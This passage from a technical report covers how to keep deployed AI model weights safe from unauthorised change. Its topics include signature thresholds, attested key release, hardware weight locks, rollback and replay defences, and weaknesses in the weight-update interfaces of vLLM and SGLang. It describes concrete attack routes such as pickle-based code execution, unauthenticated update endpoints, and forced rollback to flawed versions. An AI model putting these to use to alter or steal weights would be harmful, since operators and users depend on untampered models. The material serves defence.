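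Changes to the policy should therefore need the same approvals as changes to the model. The key service can store the signers' public keys and reject any policy without enough signatures. An administrator could then restart the service but not change the policy alone. Anyone who can replace the service's code could still remove the check, so that code needs protection too, as does each layer below it, down to the root of trust. Each layer should be checked for any one person who could overrule the other five.

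### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard that includes a signed policy of this kind. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the measurements of the software that may decrypt them. The model's builder and its custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it under a two-of-two rule with separate roles, so neither can change the conditions alone.

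The exchange resembles the one that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, with some extra checks. The key service, here called a broker, first issues a single-use challenge. The machine's attestation must include that challenge, which prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation. The policy can require evidence from the GPU as well as the central processor. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, measurements and freshness, then encrypts the model key so that only the attested program can open it. It also stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance, so that a caller cannot supply its own policy signed with its own keys.

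Public evidence for the standard is still limited. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public test suite has 91 cases across four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 in each. The cases test the protocol's logic with made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model server's logic in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran an example of this kind, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. This was a useful check of the rule, but it used no protected hardware.

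OPAQUE has also reported running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Pogorelec points out that builders still have to test the machines they plan to use, and that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware.

Siddique describes the standard as protecting "the model from the customer", which makes it a defence against theft. The standard can also optionally connect to the signing format that NVIDIA uses, which ties the manifest to a record of who published the weights.

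### Permission to run and permission to change

Key release controls where a model may run, but it controls changes to the model only if the program that receives the key also rejects unapproved weights.

In the earlier customer-service example, the company's enclave contains a generic loader whose measurement doesn't cover the weights. Suppose an employee with access to storage replaces the encrypted weights with an unencrypted set from elsewhere. If the loader accepts unencrypted files, it will load them. The key service can't prevent this, because loading unencrypted weights doesn't require a key.

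Accepting only encrypted files closes part of the gap, because some encryption methods, such as AES-GCM, let the loader detect changes made by anyone who doesn't have the data key. But the right to encrypt new files is often easier to get than the right to decrypt existing ones, since encrypting reveals no secrets. Anyone with the right to encrypt could prepare a different model that the loader would accept. For encryption to work as approval, the owner would have to guard that right as closely as a signing key.

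A more direct solution is to put the approval rule in the loader. Its code would contain the signers' public keys and the threshold, so its measurement would cover both. Before starting the model, the loader would hash everything in the protected set, compare the hashes with the signed manifest, and stop if there were too few valid signatures. With key release, the key service gives the data key only to a loader with the right measurement, so anyone who removes the approval check also loses access to the owner's weights.

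That person could still run the altered loader with a different model. Withholding a decryption key does almost nothing for the hospital that uses a freely downloadable model, because anyone can get the weights. The hospital could instead release the service's identity key only to machines that pass the attestation check. The server uses this private key to prove to users' software that it is the real service. A machine with an unapproved loader could then still run any software, but it could not pass as the hospital's service.

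The same reasoning applies to the Weight Custody Manifest. The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that an approved measurement does not make software safe, because attestation does not remove a weight-export function from an approved program. An approved program that does not check where its weights came from will also load weights from any source. An owner who wants to control updates should require the link to signed weights and have the loader enforce it.

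### Locks built into the weights

Wang and colleagues object that trusted hardware protects only the place where a model runs. Once a working copy leaves that hardware, whoever has it can use it anywhere. They therefore argue for a lock in the weights themselves.

AdaLoc ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights and uses the weights of the top 5% as its small block of editable weights. The owner removes those weights from the distributed model and keeps them as the "key", which is not a cryptographic key. An authorised machine restores them before running the model. Other systems change the selected weights in different ways, but they also store the correct values separately.

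Updating a locked model can undo the lock. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so the model can learn to work without the weights that are missing when there is no key. Wang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-152, an image classifier. They locked a model trained on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it for other tasks. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, models with three earlier locks scored between 80% and 93% without the key. Authorised users got 94%, so those locks had become nearly useless. The model locked with AdaLoc scored 10% without the key, the same as random guessing.

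AdaLoc's lock survives updates because they change only the removable weights, but authorised users may lose some accuracy. AdaLoc reached 91% on CIFAR-10, three points below the other systems, but did slightly better than full fine-tuning on a harder set with 100 categories. Results on text were also mixed, and one model's score fell from 73.5% to 67.5% on a test of sentiment in tweets.

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why removing the key should disable the model. If the lock removes a fraction *α* of the weights in each of *L* layers, the main term in their bound on the variance of the output shrinks to at most (1 − *α*)*ᴸ* of its original value. With *α* = 0.05 and 50 layers, that is less than 8%. The argument assumes an idealised network with random weights, and smaller outputs needn't mean wrong answers, since a classifier chooses whichever output is largest. The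 experiments are better evidence. An attacker who had a fifth of the relevant data and retrained the locked model reached at most 28% accuracy on any of three image tasks, while authorised users got at least 89%. All these tests used fairly small image and text classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method works on a large chatbot.

The objection is valid for theft, and Wang and colleagues present their lock as an addition to trusted hardware. The lock adds little protection against unauthorised updates, because a server in use has already restored the missing weights, and an attacker who can write to its memory can change them. Whoever supplies the key also chooses its values, so the update controller should treat a new key as a new model and require the same signatures.

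An ordinary update, such as fine-tuning, can break an older kind of lock. The model still works normally for authorised users, so the usual tests will not reveal the problem. Before signing an update to a locked model, signers should run the updated model without the key and confirm that it fails.

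## When an update may take effect

A signature threshold and a key-release policy control who can approve a change to a model, but neither makes the approval expire. If three engineers signed version 7 in March, their signatures will still be valid in December, even if the company has since found a flaw in that version and replaced it.

### Rollback, freeze and replay

Suppose version 7 of a customer-service model reveals other people's orders when a user words a request in a certain way, and version 8 fixes this. An attacker who knows the trick wants version 7 back in service. Forging signatures is too hard, but reusing genuine old files and messages may be enough to restore it.

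Rollback means reinstalling an older version that is validly signed. For example, an attacker copies the files for version 7, which is flawed, over the version 8 files and restarts the server. The loader finds genuine signatures from three of the five signers on version 7 and loads it. Rollback can also happen by accident, as in July 2025, when a code update restored obsolete instructions to Grok's prompt.

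In a freeze attack, the attacker withholds a newer version, either by blocking the download of version 8 or by answering every update request with an old list that shows version 7 as the latest. Nothing on the server changes, so a control that only looks for changes will not react.

Replay means resending a genuine message after its proper use. Suppose version 8 breaks the billing system, and the signers issue an order to return to version 7 until morning. An attacker records the order and resends it a month later. A rollback check that exempts signed orders would accept the resent order.

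### Old copies on an untrusted disk

A TEE's protected memory is empty after a restart, so any data it needs to keep, including which version it last ran, must be stored on a disk that the cloud provider controls. The TEE first seals the data, which means encrypting it with a key that only the TEE can obtain and adding an authentication tag, a short code that reveals any alteration.

But the provider can keep Monday's sealed file and hand it back on Friday. The file decrypts properly and its tag is correct, because the TEE wrote it. The restarted TEE has nothing newer to compare it with. Writing the latest version number into the same file doesn't help, because the copy from Monday still contains Monday's number.

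*CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) points out that protected virtual machines have no built-in hardware for detecting such old copies. It gives the example of model weights, where a rollback can bring back known flaws such as backdoors. The TEE therefore needs to keep at least one small piece of data where the attacker cannot restore an earlier value.

### Counters and hash chains

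A monotonic counter is a stored number that the hardware can increase but never decrease. In the simplest scheme, each update has a version number *v* and the counter holds *c*, the highest version installed so far. The update controller accepts an update only if *v* > *c*, and then raises *c* to *v*. At each restart, the loader accepts only the version whose number equals *c*. Once version 8 is installed, version 7 fails both checks.

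A counter can also protect a larger collection of files. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A program hashes each file, hashes those hashes together, adds the current counter value and signs the result. If the disk later supplies a record marked 41 while the hardware counter reads 42, the record is old.

Crashes make rollbacks harder to detect, because saving the new state and advancing the counter are separate steps. If the counter advances first and the machine crashes before the save, the newest saved state is one step behind, and a legitimate restart looks like an attack. If the save comes first, an attacker can cut the power before the counter advances and repeat the step from the old state.

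A hash chain helps because it records which steps have happened as well as how many. Each new value depends on the previous value and the latest input:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *d*ₙ)

Here *d*ₙ is the *n*-th input, *H* is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Changing, dropping or reordering any input changes every later value. The latest value stays the same short length however long the history grows. But successive hashes don't consistently increase or decrease, so the storage has to restrict who may overwrite the value.

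### Retraining inside a TEE

*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses a hash chain to protect a model that retrains inside a TEE. The model is a set of small decision trees trained on tables such as medical records. The main aim is to protect the people in those records, so training adds random noise to ensure that the finished model reveals little about any one person. A "privacy budget" limits the total that all training runs may reveal. An operator who could restore an old state could reuse the same budget repeatedly and average out the noise.

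The same protection guarantees integrity by preventing the operator from restoring an old model. It isn't meant to stop theft of the finished model, which the system is designed to release.

The sealed state on the disk contains the model, the remaining budget, a random seed, a password and the current hash-chain value. A second copy of the chain value sits in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component with a little lasting memory, which only someone with the password can overwrite. Each round of training has six steps:

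1. The TEE receives new training data and unseals its state from the disk.
2. It compares the chain value in that state with the one in the TPM, and stops if they differ.
3. It seals a copy of the new data in case of a crash.
4. It extends the chain with the new data and writes the new value to the TPM.
5. It trains the model and updates the budget.
6. It seals the new state, including the new chain value.

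The system updates the TPM before training begins. An earlier system, ElephantDP, trained first and updated its counter afterwards, so an operator could kill the TEE just before it saved anything, restart it, and repeat this without limit, learning about the data from how long each run took.

If MammothDP crashes during training, the TPM is one step ahead of the disk. A recovery routine extends the chain from the previous state using the saved data and checks that the result matches the TPM. It then repeats the training with the same seed. The table shows what happens if the operator presents various states after round *n*.

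| State presented | Result |
|---|---|
| State *n*, the latest | The TEE accepts it |
| State *n* − 1 | The normal routine refuses it; the recovery routine accepts it only with the data from round *n*, and repeats that round |
| Any older state | Both routines refuse it |
| No state, as if the system were new | Setup fails if at least one data owner refuses to send new random input |
| A forged state | Unsealing fails |

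The operator can also reset the TPM with a different password, but then the TEE's next read fails and the TEE stops. The operator can therefore always halt the service but cannot return it to an earlier state.

Kirschte and colleagues tested the system on Intel and AMD servers. Rollback protection took 0.5 seconds to set up and 5 seconds per training call. Authentication took up most of that time, while sealing took about a millisecond. A five-second delay hardly matters for a retraining run, but it would be far too long for every chat message.

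Like a signature, the chain can't detect poisoned training data. Recovery also relies on repeating a training run exactly, which is realistic for small decision trees with a fixed seed but not for a large neural network. The owner of a large network would need to test and sign the deployed weights.

### Speed and wear

Hardware counters are slow and wear out. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports an average of 60 milliseconds to advance an Intel SGX counter, and cites another measurement of about 95 milliseconds. For TPM counters, *CRISP* (2024) gives about 25 milliseconds per write and a lifetime of 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) gives the same lifetime but a slower rate of about 10 increments per second.

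These limits matter little for model releases. At one release a week, 300,000 writes would last more than 5,000 years. Even at Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, they would last about 170 years. But a program that advanced the counter ten times a second would use them up in just over eight hours. A hardware counter therefore suits a model's version number much better than an assistant's constantly changing memory.

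For data that changes often, Sommer and colleagues move the counter to a separate trusted service and group many changes under one increment. The service must first check each machine's attestation, or an attacker could attach a valid counter to the wrong program. In their tests, the interval between increments ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds. Longer intervals reduce overhead, but a crash can then undo every change since the last increment.

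Counters can also fail under physical attack. Many PCs run their TPM as firmware in the main processor and keep its data in an ordinary flash chip. Newer machines rely on counters in that chip to detect old data. Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) found in *Hello Again* that someone with physical access could defeat this protection on some machines. One maker's flash chips could leak the key that authenticates the counter, and AMD's controller did not check that an increment had succeeded. Two AMD desktops without such counters accepted an old copy of the flash contents.

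Werling and colleagues used these flaws to guess Windows PINs, not to change models. They informed the companies, but none committed to fixing the underlying flaws, although Microsoft raised its recommended minimum PIN length to six digits. Exploiting the flaws requires physical access, so they are less worrying for a model in a guarded data centre than for one on a clinic computer.

### Expiring approvals and trusted time

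A counter can't detect a freeze, in which an attacker blocks updates to keep a server on an old version. If the server has never received version 8, its counter still reads 7 and version 7 passes every check. The remedy is an approval that expires. For example, a signing service might issue a statement that version 7 is current until midnight on Friday, after which the server would need a new one. An attacker who blocks all messages can then hide version 8 only until Friday.

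Shorter approvals reduce how long a freeze can last, but they make servers depend more on the signing service. If approvals last an hour, a longer outage affects every server. For a similar problem with operating licences for AI hardware, Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a policy paper on openly released models, proposes that a missed check-in should restrict what the hardware can do without shutting it down at once. A chip can also check a licence offline, so an isolated site could receive renewals by physical delivery.

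Expiry also limits replay, but a replayed message can still do harm before it expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests numbering licences and comparing each number with a monotonic counter, so that the chip can detect licences reused or activated out of order. The same method would stop an attacker from reusing last month's instruction to return to version 7.

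An expiry date offers no protection if an attacker can set the clock. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) notes that Intel TDX includes a trusted timer, while SGX lost its timer in 2020. The paper's toolkit, Keyfort, adds trusted time to trusted execution environments on RISC-V, an open processor design that carmakers' suppliers are adopting.

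Keyfort lets only the security monitor, the trusted firmware that enforces the TEE's isolation, set the processor's timer. Programs can read the timer, which counts from the last restart. The timer can enforce a ten-minute limit, but an expiry date would also require a trusted source for the calendar time after each restart. A second clock counts only the time a protected program spends running. It suits a licence for 100 hours of use, but the operating system could postpone a deadline on this clock by not running the program.

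### Keyfort's update procedure

Keyfort also controls which version of a protected program may start. The security monitor stores each program's identifier and latest version number in memory that resists replay. It blocks any version with a lower number, which indicates a rollback, and any version with a higher number that didn't arrive through the update procedure.

An authorised party begins by announcing the program's identifier and new version number. The monitor creates the new version but doesn't let it run yet. The old version then encrypts its working data and stops accepting input. For this it uses a one-time key,

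*k* = *H*(*s*, *m*_old, *m*_new)

where *s* is a random number for this update and the other two values are the measurements of the old and new programs. The monitor pauses the old version and activates the new one, which decrypts the data and confirms that it is ready. The monitor then records the new version number, deletes the old program and lets the new one accept input. If the update fails before that confirmation, the old version resumes. The two versions never run at the same time.

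The one-time key protects the working data from theft and alteration during the handover. Moving a program to another device works in much the same way, except that both devices must run the same version.

Keyfort adds about 750 lines of trusted code: 50 for time, 160 for counters and related checks, and 540 for updates and migration. With up to 16 kilobytes of working data, an update interrupted service for less than 10 milliseconds and a migration for less than 0.7 seconds. With 1 megabyte, the largest size Wilde and colleagues tested, an update interrupted service for 2.9 seconds and a migration for 3.7 seconds.

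Gomes cites Keyfort as part of a possible foundation for governing advanced AI models, but Keyfort's tests involved far less data than a language model contains. Downtime grew in proportion to the amount of data, mainly because of encryption. At 2.9 seconds per megabyte, moving 14 gigabytes of weights would take more than 11 hours. Server processors are much faster, and Sommer and colleagues measured a common encryption method at 4.2 gigabytes per second inside a protected virtual machine. Even so, it makes more sense to load the new weights from a signed file in advance and transfer only the small amount of data that must carry over.

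The design also needs storage that resists replay. Without it, Keyfort can detect an old version only until the device restarts.

### Updates sent as differences

Sending only the weights that have changed can make updates much smaller. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose this for models that run on personal computers and office workstations. Their scheme compares the old and new weights, ignores changes no larger than about 0.0001, and sends the rest as position-value pairs. They say a minor update, which changes 2–5% of the weights, would need 95–98% less bandwidth, but they give no measurements.

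That estimate seems to leave out the positions. If each value takes two bytes and each position four, the saving is 85–94%, which is still large for a 14-gigabyte model. Compressing the positions would increase the saving.

A difference is safe only with the exact version it was made for. Let *D* be the difference between versions 7 and 8, so that *W*₈ = *W*₇ + *D*. If a server still has version 6, applying *D* produces

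*W*₆ + *D* = *W*₈ − (*W*₇ − *W*₆)

Suppose an update contains only the difference between the weights of versions 7 and 8, *D* = *W*₈ − *W*₇. Applying *D* to version 6 gives *W*₆ + *D*, which is version 8 without the changes introduced in version 7, and those changes may include a safety fix. Applying *D* twice to version 7 gives *W*₇ + 2*D*. Nobody has tested either model, even though every file involved has a valid signature.

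The signed manifest should contain the new version number and the hashes of the starting weights, the finished weights and the difference between them. The controller checks the hash of its current weights, applies the difference to a copy, and switches to the copy only if the copy's hash matches the one in the manifest. This needs room for two sets of weights, at least on disk.

Ignoring small changes also makes the rebuilt weights differ slightly from the trained weights, so their hash is different. The owner should rebuild the model in the same way as the servers, then test and sign that copy. The owner should also compute the next difference from the rebuilt copy, or the small errors will accumulate.

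Vinjam and Narukulla also propose tying weight decryption to a particular device's trusted hardware. This protects against copying the model to another device, but doesn't ensure that a difference is applied to the version it was computed from.

### Maintenance windows and outside rules

Some rules limit updates to particular times. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline, connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights, and logging each use. This is meant to prevent theft, but an attacker who wants to load an older encrypted version would also have to wait for the service to come online. The measure doesn't affect a model already in memory, and a server that crashes can't reload its weights until the service is connected.

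A maintenance window works similarly. The signed approval contains a start and end time, and the update controller installs the update only between them. The controller should check the time again just before switching models, because a cloud host can pause a virtual machine after the first check and resume it hours later.

Regulators also limit when and how companies can update some products. In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the company will test them, and their likely effects. If the FDA approves it, the company can make those changes without a new application each time, but a change outside the plan may need one.

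UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for vehicles in countries that apply it. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing updates. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It must also have enough power to complete the update. If updating while driving would be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the vehicle during the update.

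Hardware can enforce some of these conditions, such as the date, the signatures or a signal that the car is parked, but it can't determine whether a change falls within an approved plan. For example, a plan might let a company retrain a scan-reading model on images from a new scanner, provided that the model still detects 90% of tumours in a fixed test. A controller can require a signed test result showing 90%, but before signing, someone has to judge whether the training images really came from that scanner and whether the model now does worse on kinds of patients who are rare in the test.

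### Returning to an older version

Restoring an earlier model is sometimes the right decision, because the new one may crash, give worse answers or have a more serious flaw than the one it fixed. Burke and colleagues object that most rollback protection treats every return to an earlier state as an attack, although administrators often need to restore an earlier release.

The usual way to return to an earlier version is to sign its weights again under a new number. If version 8 fails, the signers approve a version 9 that contains the weights from version 7. The counter moves from 8 to 9 and never goes down, so an attacker who kept the old approval for version 7 still can't use it. The signers also have to decide whether they can tolerate the flaw in version 7 for a while, perhaps with an extra safety filter.

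Version numbers are still necessary even when every difference is tied to its starting weights. If version 9 has the same weights as version 7, the old difference from 7 to 8 would match it. The controller can reject that update only because its version number, 8, is lower than 9.

Collecting three signatures at night can delay a return to the previous version. The signers could approve the return in advance, but anyone who obtained that approval could use it at any time, so it should expire soon after the release it backs up. For installations that fail immediately, the controller can keep the old version and raise the counter only after the new one passes a start-up test. Until the test passes, an attacker has a short period to force a return to the old version by making the test fail.

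The signers also need to be sure which old version they are restoring. Burke and colleagues describe an attack in which the storage provider shows an administrator an outdated list of releases with its genuine old signature. The administrator might then choose a version that the company has since withdrawn as unsafe.

Their system, Rebound, prevents this by including the release history in the current signed state. A trusted program checks each rollback request against a policy and records who made the request and why. Rebound is mainly a defence against unauthorised change, but it also lets an owner mark an old version as permanently ineligible, so that even an administrator with permission to roll back can't restore it. Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on ordinary software releases, where it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the time of complex ones.

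## Why update code inside the inference server can be bypassed

Signature thresholds, version counters and expiry dates stop an unapproved update only if the update goes through the code that checks them. In many deployments, this check would run inside the inference server, next to the code that answers users. An attacker who can run code in that server can change the weights without running the check.

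### The argument

1. Inference software is large and processes input from strangers.
2. All the code in one process has the same privileges.
3. Code that updates a model needs permission to write to the weights.
4. A flaw anywhere in the process can therefore give an attacker that permission without the attacker passing the update check.

An inference server has to read web requests, decode images and audio, fill in the chat template, split text into tokens and schedule many users' requests across several accelerators. The code also changes quickly. vLLM's release 0.16.0, from February 2026, contained 440 changes by 203 contributors. Operators then add other software around the server. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, October 2026) described a flaw in LMCache, a caching add-on. Anyone who could reach the add-on's server over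 a network could run code on it, and no fix existed.

The more parts of a server handle outside input, the more likely it is that at least one has a flaw that lets a stranger run code. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 40 parts handle outside input, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of such a flaw. The chance of at least one flaw in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. An update checker with only one such part would have a 1% chance.

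The second premise follows from how operating systems work. A process is a running program with its own memory, and the operating system grants permissions to the process as a whole. If the weight loader may write to a region of memory, the image decoder in the same process may write to it too. In Python, the main language of many inference servers, running code can also replace other functions in the same process.

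Splitting the server into several processes doesn't help much if they accept one another's commands without checking them. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues) describes a web-facing process that forwards requests, including weight updates, to separate engine processes. An attacker who controls the web-facing process could forward their own update request. When vLLM runs on a cluster managed by the scheduling software Ray, it treats the whole cluster as one trust domain, so code on any machine is trusted as much as the main server process. The second premise therefore covers any group of processes that trust each other's commands in this way.

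The third premise holds even for a server with no update function. The server must load weights into the accelerator's memory when it starts, and it usually keeps permission to write to that memory afterwards. Deleting the update function removes a convenient tool, but an attacker who can run code in the server can still use that permission to change the weights.

### Anderson's reference monitor

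James Anderson set out the standard test for a security check in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. He used the term "reference monitor" for the component that allows or refuses each attempt to use protected data. He required that the monitor be the only way for programs to reach the data, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

An update check inside the inference server doesn't meet the requirement that programs always go through it. Malicious code in the process can write to the weights without calling the check, even if the check has no flaws. The check isn't tamper-proof either, because the same code can overwrite it or the public keys it uses. It might be only a few hundred lines long, but its behaviour depends on everything else that can write to its memory, so people would have to verify the entire server and its libraries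 for every release.

A check that runs inside the inference server therefore fails all three requirements, however carefully it is programmed. Some hardware designs try to meet them by moving both the check and the permission to write into a separate component.

### Hardy's confused deputy

An attacker may not need to run any code. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had permission to write there, although the user did not, and it could not distinguish its own permission from the user's. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

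An update function that accepts updates from anyone who can reach it is a confused deputy with permission to write to the weights. A signature check inside the server helps because the function then applies an update only if it has a valid signature, no matter who sent it. Owners should have this check even if they have nothing better. It protects against attackers who can only send requests, but not against those who can run code inside the server.

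### Why servers accept new weights while running

Most update functions in inference servers exist for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. An inference server generates the attempts because it produces text faster than training software does. After each training step, or every few steps, the trainer copies the new weights into the server so that the next attempts come from a recent version of the model. The update function lets it do this without restarting the server, which would leave expensive hardware idle each time.

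Training frameworks used to write their own code for this, usually by extending vLLM's internals. Hao and colleagues explain that most ended up with very similar extensions, which often worked only with particular versions of vLLM. In 2026 vLLM introduced a standard interface. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* describes its four phases:

1. Initialisation opens a communication channel between the trainer and the server, once, before training begins.
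2. Start prepares the server for new weights.
3. Update transfers the weights, in one batch or several.
4. Finish completes any remaining processing, such as quantisation, and can record a version label.

The trainer repeats the last three phases throughout the run. It can also pause the server in the middle of its answers, change the weights, and resume it where it stopped, so a single answer can come from two versions of the model. SGLang, another widely used open-source inference server, can report which version produced each part of an answer.

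In the largest test that Hao and colleagues report, a team called Prime-RL trained the GLM-5.1 model on 32 machines with eight H200 chips each. Half the machines ran inference and half did the training. The setup stayed stable and the weights updated normally for more than 100 training steps. Requiring three people to sign each of those updates would be impractical.

The interface relies on the trainer to determine what the weights should be. None of its four phases checks a signature or compares the weights with an approved hash. This is reasonable in a closed training cluster, where the model is still changing and has no outside users, but it is dangerous when the same software, with the same functions, is used for a public service.

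One function in the interface changes the version label without changing the weights, so the label isn't evidence of which model is running. If the update phase fails, the model stays partly reloaded while the server's health check still passes, and the trainer has to send the whole update again. On a public service, users could meanwhile get answers from an untested mixture of weights, and ordinary monitoring might not detect this. SGLang's separate engine for diffusion models, which generate images and video, handles this better because it tries to restore the original weights if any part of an update fails.

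### vLLM's development switch and API key

vLLM accepts weight transfers over its web interface only if an operator has turned on a development mode with VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1. vLLM's security guide warns operators never to use this mode in production. The mode also lets anyone who can reach the server call arbitrary internal functions.

However, the guide is unclear about whether weight updates need development mode. It lists the weight-update function among the controls that anyone can call without an API key, separately from those that need development mode, but the instructions for weight transfer say that the mode is required. An operator should plan for the function being available without development mode, because whichever account is right, the API key doesn't protect the function once it is available.

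In vLLM, an API key protects only web addresses that begin with one of four prefixes, such as /v1. Loading an adapter requires the key and two further settings, but updating weights, pausing the server and changing its scale do not require the key. vLLM also has an optional control service on a separate network port. It has no authentication or encryption, and it can start weight updates if the operator has configured them.

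Other projects make similar choices. Dynamo is NVIDIA's software for running inference across many machines. Its *RL Implementation Guide* warns that the direct weight-update routes have no authentication layer, so operators must keep them on a restricted network. According to SGLang's *RL Admin Control*, the sister project SGLang-Omni leaves its administrative functions open by default "for backward compatibility". The developers of all these systems assume a private network will keep strangers out, a normal assumption for training clusters.

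### Six flaws in SGLang

On 30 July 2026, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University published note VU#281278 about six flaws in SGLang that Apoorv Dayal had reported. Attackers could exploit most of them without logging in, and for some they needed only network access to the server.

| SGLang function | What was wrong | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Loading an adapter sent over the network | An incomplete filter for dangerous content | The ability to run code |
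| Replacing weights from disk | It could fall back to an unsafe way of opening weight files | The ability to run code |
| An optional debugging subsystem | Requests could escape its restrictions | The ability to run code |
| Fetching images for a request | No proper check on the addresses | Local files and access to internal services |
| Reporting server information | It revealed secrets if the operator had set only an admin key | API keys and details of the server's encryption key file |
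| Broadcasting weights to other machines | No authentication if the operator had set no keys | A copy of all the weights |

The flaw in weight broadcasting only enables theft. The flaws that let an attacker run code threaten both secrecy and integrity. CERT/CC says attackers might also overwrite arbitrary files on the machine. If those files included the stored model, the change would survive a restart.

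Two of the three code-execution flaws were in functions that change the deployed model. Both involved pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a malicious file may run an attacker's program. If the server opens the file before checking whether the weights inside are approved, the check comes too late because the attacker's code has already run. Checking a signature on the raw bytes first would have blocked an outsider's file without the server opening it.

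GitLab's *CVE-2025-10164* (2025) describes an earlier, similar flaw in another of SGLang's weight-update functions. Someone had already published a working attack for it, and the project did not respond to the person who reported it.

Most of SGLang's recent code-execution flaws were in parts unrelated to updates, as the co-location argument predicts. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), from May, concerned the server's optional mode for generating images and other media. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), from mid-July, concerned an optional backup system for models spread over several machines. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) reported that versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 could run an attacker's code while evaluating a filter. Together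 with the July note on six flaws, that makes seven code-execution flaws between May and October. Only two were in functions that change the model, so removing SGLang's update functions would have left the other five.

It is hard to tell whether SGLang has completely fixed the flaws from VU#281278. When CERT/CC published the note, no patch existed and its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed, though the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with a safer format. OSV's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), a database entry for the flaw in replacing weights from disk, lists 0.5.15 as the last affected version but doesn't list a fixed one. OSV last changed that entry in August, and SGLang has since reached at least version 0.5.23.

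SGLang has tightened access to weight updates. According to documentation from early December 2026, including SGLang's *Native API*, the weight-update functions reject every request unless the operator set a separate admin key when starting the server. The ordinary API key doesn't unlock them. This improvement deals with the missing authentication, but it doesn't settle whether a malicious weight file could still run code if an attacker obtained the admin key.

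SGLang's developers have fully fixed some earlier problems. Cullen, who writes many of CERT/CC's notes on the project, reported in March that version 0.5.10 fixed another group of flaws.

These advisories describe what an attacker could do, but none gives a count of attacks or reports that anyone altered a model's weights. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026) records that a proof of concept for the flaw in replacing weights from disk existed one day after publication, but that is not evidence of real attacks. The lack of reported cases isn't very reassuring, because a company that never checks the weights in accelerator memory would have little chance of noticing a careful change. But as Banerjee and Aarne point out, ordinary criminals would earn little from tampering. The true number of altered models could be zero or considerably higher.

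### Firewalls and authentication

Many engineers would reply that strangers should never be able to reach an update function. CERT/CC advised SGLang users to keep the server off untrusted networks and disable functions they didn't use. The vLLM project recommends a reverse proxy, a separate server in front that forwards only requests for approved functions. These measures take little effort and would have stopped most strangers from exploiting most of the flaws described above, so operators should use them.

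An inference server has to accept requests from users, and a request can contain an attack. A flaw in SGLang's debugging subsystem let attackers run code through inference requests when an operator had turned that subsystem on. A firewall that allowed users' requests would have allowed the attack too.

The image-fetching flaw provided another way around a firewall. A user could supply an internal address instead of an image's, and the server would act as a confused deputy by contacting that address from inside the private network. SGLang's weight-update functions expect a different type of web request from an image fetch, so this flaw alone might not have let an attacker change a model. It could still have exposed passwords or keys that would help an attacker do so.

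Authentication code can be faulty too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a way to use vLLM's API without the key that the operator had set. The security company X41 found the flaw while auditing the source code. Version 0.22.0 fixed it, but every earlier version from 0.3.0 onward was affected. The official severity rating assumes no effect on integrity, which fits a server that only answers questions. However, some operators let administrators load adapters while the server is running, and the same key protects that function. On those servers, the flaw could presumably have allowed an unapproved update.

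Even a perfect login check wouldn't enforce a rule that three of five signers must approve each file, because it only verifies that whoever is connecting has an admin key. If one admin key is enough to replace the weights, its holder can bypass the signature threshold, much as a lone policy administrator can. Insiders and automated training jobs may well have the key for legitimate reasons.

### Memory-safe languages

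A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. C and C++ don't guarantee this, and attackers commonly exploit the resulting mistakes to run code. Rewriting inference software in a memory-safe language would therefore remove some serious flaws.

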